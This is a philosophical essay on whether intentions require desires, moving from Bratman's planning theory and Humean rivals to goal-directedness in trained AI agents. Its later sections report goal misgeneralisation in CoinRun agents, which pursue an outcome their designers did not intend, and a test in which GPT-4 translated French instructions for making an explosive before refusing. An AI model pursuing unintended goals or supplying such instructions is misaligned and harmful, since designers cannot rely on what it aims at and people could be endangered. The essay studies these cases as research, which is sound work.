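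In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman starts with intentions about the future, whereas philosophers who start with action, as Davidson did, are tempted to explain these intentions, like actions, by a desire and a belief. Bratman asks why people form intentions in advance when they could decide everything at the time, and gives two answers. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they have to act, so it helps to have decided earlier. People also need to coordinate their activities with one another and with other people's. For example, once a woman has settled on coming to lunch, her sister can buy food for it and the woman can turn down other invitations.

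### Wanting to play basketball and intending to

Bratman thinks that intentions, unlike ordinary desires, control what a person does, resist reconsideration, and serve as inputs to further reasoning. He illustrates the first of these features in a passage from 1990, which Michael Wooldridge quotes in his lecture slides *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*. If Bratman wants to play basketball this afternoon, his desire is "merely a potential influencer" of what he will do, because it competes with his other desires. Once he intends to play, "the matter is settled", and when the afternoon comes he will normally just go and play.

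An intention to play differs from even the strongest desire to play, because someone can want to play more than he wants to do anything else and still not have made up his mind. Once he has, he will tend not to go over the pros and cons again, and he will start to think about practical matters such as when to leave and whether his shoes are in the car. Someone who only wants to play may also think about his shoes, but he doesn't need to yet.

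The resistance to reconsideration has limits. If he learns that the court has closed, he has to think again, because he can't rationally intend to do what he believes he can't do. Less drastic news is harder to deal with. Davidson compared an intention for the future to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on if her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison can mislead. Suppose the woman learns on Thursday that a coach would cost a little less than the train. If she started from scratch, her present desires and beliefs would lead her to choose the coach. But she has fitted other plans around the train, and reopening the question would be more trouble than the saving is worth, so it is reasonable for her to take the train.

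The woman needn't work any of this out. People would get stuck if they regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate, so they mostly rely on habits. Bratman counts such a habit as reasonable if it can be expected to satisfy the person's rational desires well enough over the long run. Desire therefore helps to justify the habit, but it needn't favour what the woman does on a particular morning.

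Bratman doesn't think intentions are beliefs either. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give two reasons. The first is that intentions move people to act, though Marušić and Schwenkler think some beliefs do too. The second is that people can choose between options they find equally good, as in the case of the two bookshops.

### What plans require

These features of intention come with norms, which Bratman defends by considering what plans are for. The first, strong consistency, requires that a person be able to carry out all her intentions in a world where her beliefs are true. The second, means-end coherence, requires her to fill in her plans with means and preliminary steps by the time she believes she needs them. On Wednesday, she can reasonably intend to visit her sister on Saturday without knowing how she will get there. If the last suitable train is about to leave and she still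 doesn't know, she has failed to fill in her plan in time. Her plans also need stability, since she can't coordinate anything around a plan that she keeps reconsidering.

Desires, unlike intentions, don't have to be consistent with each other. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) says that he can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, knowing that he can't do both, but that he would be irrational if he intended to do both.

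In the same paper, Bratman describes an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, aiming at a target with each hand. The man knows that if he is about to hit both targets, the machines will shut down. But the games are difficult and there is a reward for hitting either target, so it makes sense to try for both. If he intended to hit each target, he would have two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which would be irrational. Since the man isn't irrational, and has no more reason to intend to hit one target than the other, Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither. Yet if the man hits one, he hits it intentionally.

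This example supports the asymmetry between intention and belief a little. The man's end in moving his left hand is to hit the left-hand target, but he doesn't intend to hit it, so having an end can't always consist in intending it. Perhaps he has this end because he wants to hit the target. But he does intend to *shoot* at each target, and we would need a further argument to show that a desire has to explain every such intention.

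### From the sister to the alarm clock

Earlier intentions give people problems to solve and rule out some of the solutions. Suppose that on Wednesday the woman decides to visit her sister on Saturday. She now has to work out how to get there. She could take the 7.40, a coach at about the same time, or a train at noon. But she has already arranged to be home by four to let a plumber in, which rules out the noon train, however much she would like to sleep late. In Bratman's own example, a man who intends to fly home on Sunday evening rules out the afternoon limousine to the airport because he is meeting an old friend then.

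The woman still has to choose between the 7.40 train and the coach. The train is faster, the coach is cheaper, and she would rather save time than money. Her desires play a part here, as Bratman says they do when the man chooses between a cab and a bus. But her preference for saving time explains only why she intends to take the train *rather than* the coach, while her earlier intention explains why she intends to go at all. She needn't find anything attractive about the 7.40 except that it gets her there sooner.

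By Friday there is only one option left to consider. She intends to catch the 7.40, and she knows from experience that she will sleep through it without an alarm. Brunero, in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, sets out reasoning of this kind in a pattern that fits her case:

- Intention: I shall catch the 7.40.
- Belief: I shall catch the 7.40 only if I set an alarm.
- Intention: I shall set an alarm.

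The pattern doesn't include a desire to set an alarm, and she may hate alarms. If she wants to set it, in the broad sense of "want", that is because she has seen that she must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention counts "He intends to do A because he intends to do B" among the ordinary ways of explaining what people intend.

Brunero points out that discovering a necessary means isn't practical reasoning by itself. A woman who intends to catch a train may know that she needs an alarm, but her flatmate may know this too without intending to do anything about it. The woman reasons practically when she combines this belief with her intention. She doesn't need a further premise that she *ought* to intend to set the alarm. Brunero objects that if people needed such premises, nobody could reason about means without the concept of what one ought to do, which would make ordinary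 reasoning too sophisticated.

The pattern also does not require her to set the alarm. If the only train left at four in the morning, she might give up the visit. Brunero compares her to someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but gives up one of these beliefs when he finds good evidence against *q*. An intention and a belief therefore seem to explain a new intention much as two beliefs explain a third.

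She doesn't intend everything she expects her actions to cause. Wooldridge's slides mention someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain. Similarly, the woman may expect her alarm to wake the flatmate, but she doesn't intend to wake him. If he turns out to be away, she won't look for another way to wake him.

### How far this goes against the asymmetry

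A defender of the asymmetry can accept nearly all of this and ask why she decided on Wednesday to visit her sister. She didn't form *that* intention because of an earlier one, or if she did, we can ask about the earlier one. Bratman supports the defender here, because he holds that a person forms an intention on the basis of her desires and beliefs, which supply reasons for and against the options. He assumes that practical rationality is "at bottom" a matter of satisfying rational desires. In his account, earlier intentions provide only what he calls framework reasons, which determine which options are relevant and admissible. These reasons have rational force only because planning helps people satisfy their desires in the long run.

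It helps to separate three claims that one could make against the asymmetry:

- An intention is not a desire, or a desire together with a belief.
- We can explain some intentions without citing a desire that the person has at the time.
- Some intentions have no desire anywhere in their history.

According to planning theory, intentions aren't desires. The theory also supports the claim that we can explain some intentions without citing a current desire, because the woman's intention to catch the train can explain why she intends to set an alarm, even if her longing has faded since Wednesday. But it doesn't support the claim that some intentions have no desire in their history, since Bratman's own examples begin with people who want something.

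His theory doesn't rule out such intentions either. Suppose the woman decided on Wednesday to go only because she had promised. She would still have to find a way to get there, exclude the noon train and set her alarm, and her earlier intentions would explain her later ones just as before. Bratman's remark about rational desires concerns what makes intentions reasonable, so someone who accepted it could still think that a judgement sometimes causes an intention without a desire. Planning theory doesn't settle the dispute over whether judgements can produce intentions as they produce beliefs.

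Some philosophers give intentions more independence than Bratman does. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, imagines offering someone thirty dollars now to mow a lawn for the next ten weeks. Once the man has the money, he has nothing more to gain by mowing, but if he agreed sincerely, it seems rational for him to mow. David Gauthier thinks it is, provided that agreeing and mowing leaves him better off than never agreeing would have. On this view, his commitment gives him a reason to mow that doesn't depend on his now wanting to. Howard Sobel complains that this makes actions rational by something like magic. But even if Gauthier is right, the man agreed to mow because he wanted thirty dollars, so his intention can be traced back to a desire.

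The asymmetry can therefore survive planning theory if its defender restricts it to how intentions begin. He has to make a similar concession about belief anyway. The woman may believe that her sister's town has two stations but have no idea where she learned this, and we can still say that evidence explains her belief. The defender can say that a desire explains her intention to set an alarm in the same indirect way. But he can then claim only that whoever intends something once had a desire that explains the intention, not that the person still has it.

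### Sinhababu's reduction

Humeans needn't retreat this far if an intention is itself a desire. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that this is what human intentions are. On his account, a person intends something if she meets three conditions:

1. She desires it.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the thing she desires more likely.
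3. If she believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would cause her to start behaving in that way, without further practical reasoning.

The woman wants to see her sister, and believes she can make this more likely by boarding the 7.40 on Saturday morning. If she would simply board it when the time came, her desire to see her sister is also her intention to do so. Sinhababu then tries to explain each feature that Bratman thinks desires and beliefs can't explain.

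Bratman argued that desires don't control conduct, using the example of a man who most wants to go to a library at noon. When noon comes, the man may still be thinking of taking the afternoon off and going to a concert. Sinhababu replies that this shows only that a desire isn't enough, since a desire together with a suitable belief can move someone to act and so can control what he does. This is true, but the man may also believe that walking down the road will get him to the library. He lacks a desire and belief that would make him set off without further reasoning. Someone who has decided to go does have them, and saying so is close to saying that the question is settled for him. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen 2019), a thesis on whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, defends Sinhababu against several older objections but criticises his use of a counterfactual condition.

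Sinhababu divides the resistance to reconsideration into two parts. The first is that people don't constantly reopen their decisions, which he thinks needs little explanation, since they don't constantly reopen their beliefs either. The second is that having one intention usually keeps people from forming another that conflicts with it. He explains this by their beliefs about what they will do. If Mike believes at eight o'clock that he will go to the library at noon, he won't plan to be elsewhere then, even if he doesn't yet desire to go. People who do have conflicting intentions have the same problem as people with conflicting beliefs. If Tim intends to be at a film from six to eight and in a restaurant at seven, he believes both that he will be in the restaurant at seven and that he won't.

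This works well for people who are confident they will do what they intend, but less well for Bratman's absent-minded cyclist, who intends to stop at a bookshop although he doubts he will. He would still be making a mistake if he also planned to be across town at that time, even though he doesn't believe he will stop. The video game raises a related difficulty. The player wants to hit each target, believes that aiming at it will help, and acts accordingly, so by Sinhababu's definition he intends to hit both. Sinhababu could say there is nothing wrong with this, since the player doesn't believe he will hit either. But then intentions needn't be consistent in the way Bratman thinks, and Sinhababu and Bratman partly mean different things by "intention". Sinhababu says he isn't trying to explain what makes action rational, so he can leave Bratman's norms aside, but a defender of planning theory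 will think he has left out much of what an intention is.

Sinhababu has a simpler explanation of how intentions enter into further reasoning. As Hume observed, a desire directs a person's attention to whatever might bring about what she wants. Someone who wants to get to the library notices that a bus goes there, and his desire combines with this belief to produce an intention to take the bus. On this account, the woman's desire to see her sister, together with her beliefs about trains and sleep, leads her to set her alarm. If so, Brunero's pattern does include a desire, which he calls an "intention".

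The account also explains why some intentions last longer than others. A man in a pie-eating contest who intends to eat three pies may change his mind after one because he is no longer hungry. In Sinhababu's example, Susie intends to leave her boyfriend, who steals from her, and knows exactly how he will plead. When she sees and hears him pleading, she decides he is worth it. She has learned nothing new, but vivid images strengthen desires. Sinhababu thinks it is unclear how Bratman could explain such differences in stability.

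Michael Ridge, in "Humean Intentions" (1998), takes a different approach to stability. He adds a further desire to the desire-belief account: someone who intends to do something also desires not to deliberate further about whether to do it unless relevant new information turns up. He calls this a desire because it works together with beliefs, as other desires do. If the woman notices that she is reconsidering her decision although nothing has changed, she will typically stop.

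Sinhababu objects that a desire not to deliberate further would direct an agent's attention to her own thinking, so she would keep checking whether she had started to deliberate again. People don't usually do this after making a decision. Someone with an idle afternoon might also not mind deliberating further, but he would still intend to do what he had decided to do. These objections assume that desires have the effects on attention that Sinhababu ascribes to them. But Tolvanen notes that Ridge has a thin conception of desire as a disposition, whereas Sinhababu's thick conception includes several other properties. On the thin conception, the agent's desire not to deliberate may just be her tendency to stop deliberating. If so, Ridge avoids the objections, but citing the desire adds little to Bratman's observation that people who intend something have this tendency.

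### When the desire has gone

The accounts differ most clearly over a person who keeps to a plan after losing the desire that led to it. Suppose the woman decided to visit because she missed her sister, and nobody is expecting her because the visit is meant to be a surprise. On Thursday the sisters talk for a long time on the phone, and by Friday the woman no longer misses her sister. She hasn't thought about whether to cancel. At bedtime she remembers the 7.40 and sets the alarm.

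For Bratman, her intention to catch the train explains this. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, agrees that an intention can move someone to act after the desire behind it has gone, and concludes that a person doesn't need a desire and a belief to be motivated. If Sinhababu is right, however, her intention is the desire and can't outlast it, so he has to find a desire that she still has on Friday night.

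Sinhababu could say that she still wants to see her sister but that the desire has become less vivid. This is often true. A photograph of her sister might bring the longing back, and she might be disappointed if her sister went away for the weekend. But suppose the photograph leaves her cold and she would be relieved to hear that her sister was away. She still gets up when the alarm goes off, because it hasn't occurred to her to do anything else. Sinhababu explains many features of intention by how desires direct attention and respond to vivid images. If these signs are missing, he has much less reason to say that the desire is there.

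He could suggest a different desire. Mintoff quotes Bratman's observation that a person might just want "to stick to her guns" or to improve her reputation for steadfastness. Some people do, but the woman hasn't told anybody about her plan, and she may not care about being steadfast about weekend trips. Even if she did, wanting to stick to her plans is different from wanting to see her sister, which is her end in catching the train.

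Ridge's extra desire doesn't solve the problem either. It might keep her from reopening the question, but it doesn't explain why she sets the alarm. To explain that, Ridge also needs her desire to make the visit. On his thin conception of desire, she may still have this desire, because she is still disposed to go. But then all that remains after the longing has gone is that she is settled on going, and calling this a desire doesn't explain it.

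So it seems we can explain some intentions without citing a current desire for the end. But if the woman noticed on Friday night that she no longer wanted to go, she would probably reconsider. Bratman would expect this, since he thinks intentions normally resist reconsideration only until a relevant belief or desire changes. Her intention has survived partly because she hasn't noticed the change, so a Humean might treat the case as a lapse of attention, like driving to an old address. To answer this objection, we need cases where people notice that their desires have changed and keep to their plans anyway.

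### Resolutions

Holton describes someone who judges in the morning that it would be best to work that evening, which is also what he most wants to do. But he knows that by evening he will want more to do something else, so he resolves to work. For Holton, a resolution is an intention partly meant to defeat contrary inclinations that the person expects. He distinguishes weakness of will, which is being too ready to abandon resolutions, from akrasia. A man who thinks he should give up meat but has never intended to is akratic without being weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to give it up and kept giving in.

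Holton's main example is a smoker who would rather give up soon than not, but who, whenever someone offers her a cigarette, would rather smoke it than resist. One more cigarette seems compatible with giving up soon. If she always acts on her strongest desire, she will keep putting off giving up until after the next cigarette.

A Humean can reply that the smoker also has a strong desire to be resolute. If she resolves to stop on Monday, smoking on Monday will frustrate this desire, so even an arbitrary date makes a difference. Or she may believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette, and that she never will if she doesn't. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe both, since the first cigarette may be the easiest to refuse, and many people give up only after several failures. He also thinks that the desire to be resolute would have to be so strong that it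 approached a fetish.

Holton's more basic objection is that keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle, not like one desire defeating a weaker one. People who restrain their emotions or thoughts also show signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. This isn't strong evidence against the Humean, because two conflicting desires might also produce a struggle. Holton admits that choosing from a long and attractive menu can take effort, and that some evidence suggests this effort has the same kinds of effect as keeping a resolution.

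Holton also cites Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came back and get two. Children who could see the two cookies they were waiting for did far worse at waiting than children who couldn't see any. The children who waited longest sometimes reminded themselves quietly of what they were doing, but mostly they sang, covered their eyes or made up games, and one fell asleep. Holton thinks seeing the cookies made the children reconsider whether to wait, and that the successful ones kept their resolution by not reconsidering it.

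If vivid images strengthen desires, as Sinhababu says, one might expect the sight of two cookies to help a child wait for two cookies. It made waiting harder, which fits Holton's explanation better. Sinhababu could answer that the sight of any cookie makes a child want to eat one *now*. That is plausible, so the experiments don't show which explanation is right. But he must also say that the child who was singing with her hands over her eyes kept waiting because she desired two cookies, although she was doing her best not to think about them.

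Resolutions therefore strengthen the case that an intention can move people to act without a current desire that supports it, or against their current desires. But resolutions don't show that an intention can begin without a desire. The smoker wanted to quit smoking when she made her resolution, and the child wanted two cookies. Holton describes intentions as preserving the motivational power of earlier desires.

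Even if Sinhababu can explain all these cases, his conclusion is weaker than the asymmetry, because he claims only that *human* intentions consist of desires placed among suitable beliefs. He allows that aliens or angels could have intentions with a different make-up, and that people could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions weren't composed of desires and beliefs. The asymmetry is supposed to hold for anyone who acts for an end, so a law of human psychology can't establish it.

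## Learned agents with trained goals

People have been building software on Bratman's model of planning since the late 1980s. Programmers write the goals into a dedicated part of the program, so they are easy to identify. Many artificial agents now get their goals from training instead, and nobody can simply read those goals by inspecting the agent. If the asymmetry between intention and belief holds for anything that acts for an end, it should hold for both sorts of agent.

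### Goals in a separate store

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and runs on belief-desire-intention software. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe how such software usually works. The robot's beliefs are entries about the building, such as that a parcel is waiting at reception. Its desires are entries for states it is to bring about, such as the parcel being in room 12 and its battery being full. Its intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit. The desires may conflict, but the intentions must be consistent, as in Bratman's theory.

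In each cycle, the program reads its sensors and revises its beliefs so that they don't contradict one another. It generates desires from its beliefs and current intentions, filters out those it can't achieve, and adopts some of the rest as intentions. It then carries out a plan, which in most systems a programmer wrote in advance.

This robot fits the asymmetry almost perfectly. An engineer explaining why it intends to take the parcel to room 12 would cite an entry among its desires that was there before the intention, but she could explain its belief that the corridor is clear by citing a sensor reading, without mentioning its desires. The robot fits because its designers modelled it on the everyday picture of the mind. They could have added a rule that turns the belief that reception has asked for a delivery straight into an intention to make one. A Humean might call that rule a desire,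 but it would not be among the robot's entries for desires.

Programmers can use machine learning for any stage of the cycle, but they have seldom used it for desires. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that combined learning with agents of this kind, and found that 62 used it for planning and 46 used it to represent beliefs. In their text they count only six that used it to represent desires, although their table lists 15, and many of these build on models of what *other* agents want. None used learning to generate the agent's desires. In this tradition, people supply the agent's ends and mostly use learning for its beliefs and plans.

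### Reward and what it leaves behind

In reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent with rewards instead of writing down a goal for it to consult. Ashton and Franklin (2025) describe the process in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. The agent receives a description of the state of the world, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from a state or an action. The policy usually stays fixed after training.

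Suppose engineers train the delivery robot this way, with a reward of 10 for each parcel that reaches room 12. We can then ask which component, if any, is its desire to deliver parcels.

Being trained on a reward is different from wanting it. The reward is a signal that the training process uses to change the robot, and once training is over, the engineers can switch the signal off and the robot will behave as before. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for saying "thank you" may say it all her life without wanting praise. If she earns gold stars for learning her tables, she will come to believe that seven eights are 56, but she doesn't believe it for the sake of the stars. In both cases the reward helps explain how she came to be as she is, but doesn't settle what she now aims at.

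The value estimate is inside the robot and can guide its actions. But training corrects the estimate whenever the reward is higher or lower than predicted, so the estimate is meant to fit the world. It is more like a belief that going down the corridor would be good than a desire to go. The robot still needs a way to get from the estimate to an action, usually a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate. That rule favours no particular outcome, much like a person's readiness to do what she judges best.

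The policy is the best candidate for the robot's desire, because it disposes the robot to get parcels to room 12, and such a disposition is a desire in the broad sense. But the policy also contains whatever the robot has learned about corridors and doors. It functions as both belief and desire, so we can't expect to find the desire as a separate part. The robot may still have a trained goal, meaning an outcome that its behaviour is directed at because of training. We have to look at more than the reward to find out what this goal is.

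### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, though it still avoided obstacles well. Researchers call this "goal misgeneralisation" because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but the goal its designers had in mind does not.

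In the training levels, an agent that went for the coin and an agent that went for the right-hand wall would have earned the same reward, so training could not favour either one. Someone watching the agent play those levels couldn't have told which it was going for.

Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the same result. They also found that scattering the training coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. It suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A different training method, which let the agent keep learning in the new levels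 without reward information, produced an agent that went back for the coin. Going back is better evidence of a goal than the number of coins collected, since an agent that only heads right will run into some coins.

These were small networks playing a simple game, so the results don't indicate how often larger systems acquire goals their designers didn't intend. They do show that an agent can be trained on a reward for one thing and end up directed at another. But it is unclear whether the first agent was acting for the sake of reaching the right-hand wall or just had a habit of moving right.

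### Spoiled food

Psychologists had faced the same question about rats. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then removed the lever and gave some of the rats pellets followed by a drug that made them ill, so that these rats no longer wanted the pellets. When the lever came back, they pressed it less than rats that hadn't been put off the food. No pellets arrived during this final test, so the rats couldn't have learned during it that pressing brought something unpleasant. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

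Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing even though the food was spoiled for them. The pressing had become a habit. Before the food was spoiled, both groups of rats would have looked as if they were pressing for food, but only the rats with less training were pressing *in order to* get something.

Engineers could run a similar test on the delivery robot. They would place it in room 12 with a parcel several times and penalise it for delivering there, keeping it out of the corridor during this training. Then they would return it to reception and see whether it set off, without further rewards or penalties. If the robot had been making its trips for the sake of delivery, it should stay at reception.

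What happens depends on how the robot works. A "model-free" agent doesn't learn or use a model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions. Its estimate of the value of entering the corridor would still reflect the old rewards, so it would normally set off. A "model-based" agent could work out that the corridor leads to a delivery and that deliveries now bring a penalty. If the engineers had already fixed the policy, the robot wouldn't learn from penalties. It would have to get the information another way, such as from a sign saying that room 12 no longer accepts parcels, and it would need to have learned what such signs mean.

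Dickinson took results like these as evidence that a rat's action can depend on a desire for the food as well as a belief about the lever. They are better evidence of a desire than the mere fact that the rat acts, because the researchers changed what the food was worth to the rat without changing what it knew about the lever, and its behaviour changed accordingly. So we can identify a state apart from the pressing it explains. But the test doesn't show what kind of state it is. If a person stopped visiting her sister on learning that the visits did no good, the change could be in her judgement about whether to go or in what she felt like doing.

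### Giving the outcome away

One way to test whether an agent is acting for an outcome is to ask what would happen if it could have the outcome anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

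Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the robot. If it takes the corridor, it delivers the parcel but scrapes a wall, which makes no difference to it. If it waits at reception, it gets 0.

| | Taking the corridor | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 | 0 |
| Delivery guaranteed if it waits | 10 | 10 |
| Scrape guaranteed if it waits | 10 | 0 |

The robot intends to deliver the parcel because waiting would be just as good as going if the parcel would reach room 12 anyway. It doesn't intend to scrape the wall, since waiting would still be worth nothing even if the wall would get scraped anyway.

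In simplified notation, where U is what the agent gets, π is the policy it follows and π′ is an alternative, an outcome can count as intended only if:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have made it]

The E means the average over the ways things might turn out. For the delivery this gives 10 ≤ 10, which is true, and for the scrape it gives 10 ≤ 0, which is false.

Guaranteeing both the delivery and the scrape would make waiting worth 10, but the robot doesn't intend the scrape, because guaranteeing the delivery alone would also make waiting worth 10. Ward and colleagues therefore count only the smallest sets of outcomes that meet the condition. Such a set can contain more than one outcome. If the robot also collects the post on its way, and this is worth another 10, taking the corridor is worth 20. Guaranteeing only the delivery or only the post would make waiting worth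 just 10, so the robot intends both together. The definition covers means as well as final ends. In one of their examples, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and operate the espresso machine.

This analysis depends on the numbers in the table. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome can affect its utility, the measure of how good things are for it. They say their definition captures the legal notion of direct intent, which requires the agent to desire what it intends. So the definition presupposes something like a desire, and we can't use it as independent evidence that intention needs one. It also presupposes desire only in the broad sense, since the 10 could represent how much a person would enjoy making the delivery or how strongly she judges that she ought to make it.

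Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that can be applied without knowing the agent's utility function. The test is whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always acts optimally under some utility function and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Other agents can pass the behavioural test without having such a function.

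They apply this test to CoinRun. When the coin was right in front of the original agent, it still headed for the end of the level, so it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied positions did change course. Putting a coin within reach doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, but the two agents clearly behaved differently.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. In a more awkward case, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions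 *so that* he would know how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted its goal from being helpful towards avoiding harm. As with Sehon's counterfactuals, a change in circumstances can alter an agent's goal as well as reveal it.

### Intending without planning

Ashton and Franklin argue that model-free agents can have intentions even though they don't plan. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Planning is not part of this definition. People also do many things intentionally out of habit, and a model-free agent that applies its policy resembles a person who recognises a familiar situation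 and responds as usual.

Direct reward for an outcome might supply the wanting that Duff requires. CoinRun makes this doubtful, since the original agent was rewarded for reaching the coin and later ignored the coin. If we say instead that an agent wants whatever its behaviour is now directed at, Duff's first condition adds little to the observation that the agent behaves that way.

The comparison with habit is also weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin draw on Markus Schlosser, who thinks a habitual action can be intentional only if the person once consciously formed a relevant intention. A driver who changes gear without thinking once set out to learn to drive, but a model-free robot has no such history. It can still control what it does, for instance by steering round a chair, and its behaviour is purposive at least in the way humming a tune is. But if it would keep carrying parcels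 to room 12 after deliveries had lost their value, it is hard to see delivery as the end for which it goes there.

Patrick Butlin made a similar distinction in 2023. He argued that artificial reinforcement learners can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. We would expect agents in this second group to pass a devaluation test.

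How engineers train an agent doesn't settle how it works afterwards. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, had learned to form plans inside its network. When the researchers altered these plans, the agent's moves changed. So an agent may plan even if nobody built it to, and researchers have to examine its network to find out.

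### Maps and plans inside a network

Looking at behaviour alone also makes it hard to tell whether an agent that fails lacks the goal or the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by using subtasks to infer each model's capabilities, then measuring how far it used them towards the goal of the whole task. This improves on counting successes, but it still relies on behaviour.

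In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. They also trained small additional networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were about 70% accurate and showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area, but the walls were unclear.

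The researchers then checked the model's moves against these maps. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available according to the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map. Many of the mistakes therefore look like sensible steps by an agent that is wrong about where things are. The evidence is limited, because the moves fitted the real grid even more often, about 87% of the time. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred map to one exact position for the agent and one for the goal.

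Another test used probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, the best probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes predicted all of the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, using activity recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore holds some information about later moves, but much less than a person who has settled on a route.

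It isn't clear that this information is an intention. A state that predicts an agent's behaviour may be a by-product of whatever causes that behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They leave open whether the states they decoded cause the behaviour. Bush's Sokoban experiment gives stronger evidence that decoded states can cause behaviour.

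The probes also didn't find anything that is clearly a desire. They recovered the location of the goal square, which is information about the world. The model headed there because of its instructions and a trained readiness to follow them. Training also seems to have left it with attractions of its own. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

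### How goals and beliefs respond to news

Training gives an agent both its ways of tracking the world and its goals. A trained delivery robot registers locked doors and heads for room 12 because the same adjustments to its network increased its reward. So we can't distinguish the robot's beliefs from its intentions by saying that evidence produced the beliefs and desire produced the intentions. If being trained on a reward counted as having a desire, the robot's beliefs would depend on desire too.

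Any difference between beliefs and desires has to lie in how they respond to new observations. A trained agent can show this contrast, which Smith describes, as well as a person can. If a robot finds a corridor door locked, it should stop treating that route as open but keep its goal and try the stairs.

But this doesn't explain why the robot has *this* goal. Suppose it heads for room 12 because the parcel is labeled 12. Seeing the label gave it that goal through a trained disposition to take parcels to the rooms on their labels. Similarly, seeing that a door is locked gives it something like a belief through a trained disposition to update its map. So far the two cases are parallel, as we would expect from the parity argument.

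The devaluation test shows a difference between goals and beliefs. If deliveries lost their value, a robot that made them for the sake of something would stop turning labels into goals. But no outcome's loss of value should make it stop registering that a door is locked once it has seen the lock. It might stop *looking* at doors, but looking is an action. This supports a modest version of the asymmetry, on which goals depend on something being worth achieving and beliefs don't. It gives less support to the claim that a desire must come first, since what the robot registers as worth achieving could depend on what it observes.

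### The agent who planned a party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some artificial agents already have desires. They mean language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a program for making plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

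Several theories of desire seem to apply to this agent. Robert Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent was disposed to bring about a party. Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that an agent has the desires that make good sense of its behaviour, and it is hard to make sense of all those conversations without supposing that the agent wanted the party. Even philosophers who connect desire with attention might agree, because the Smallville agents consider their goals when deciding which new observations to attend to.

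On the hedonic theory, by contrast, desiring something involves being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so. If language agents can't feel anything, then on this theory they have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone whose desires move her to act from duty without pleasure. This is a good reason to reject the hedonic theory as an account of everything that motivates people, but it won't persuade someone who uses "desire" in the narrow sense.

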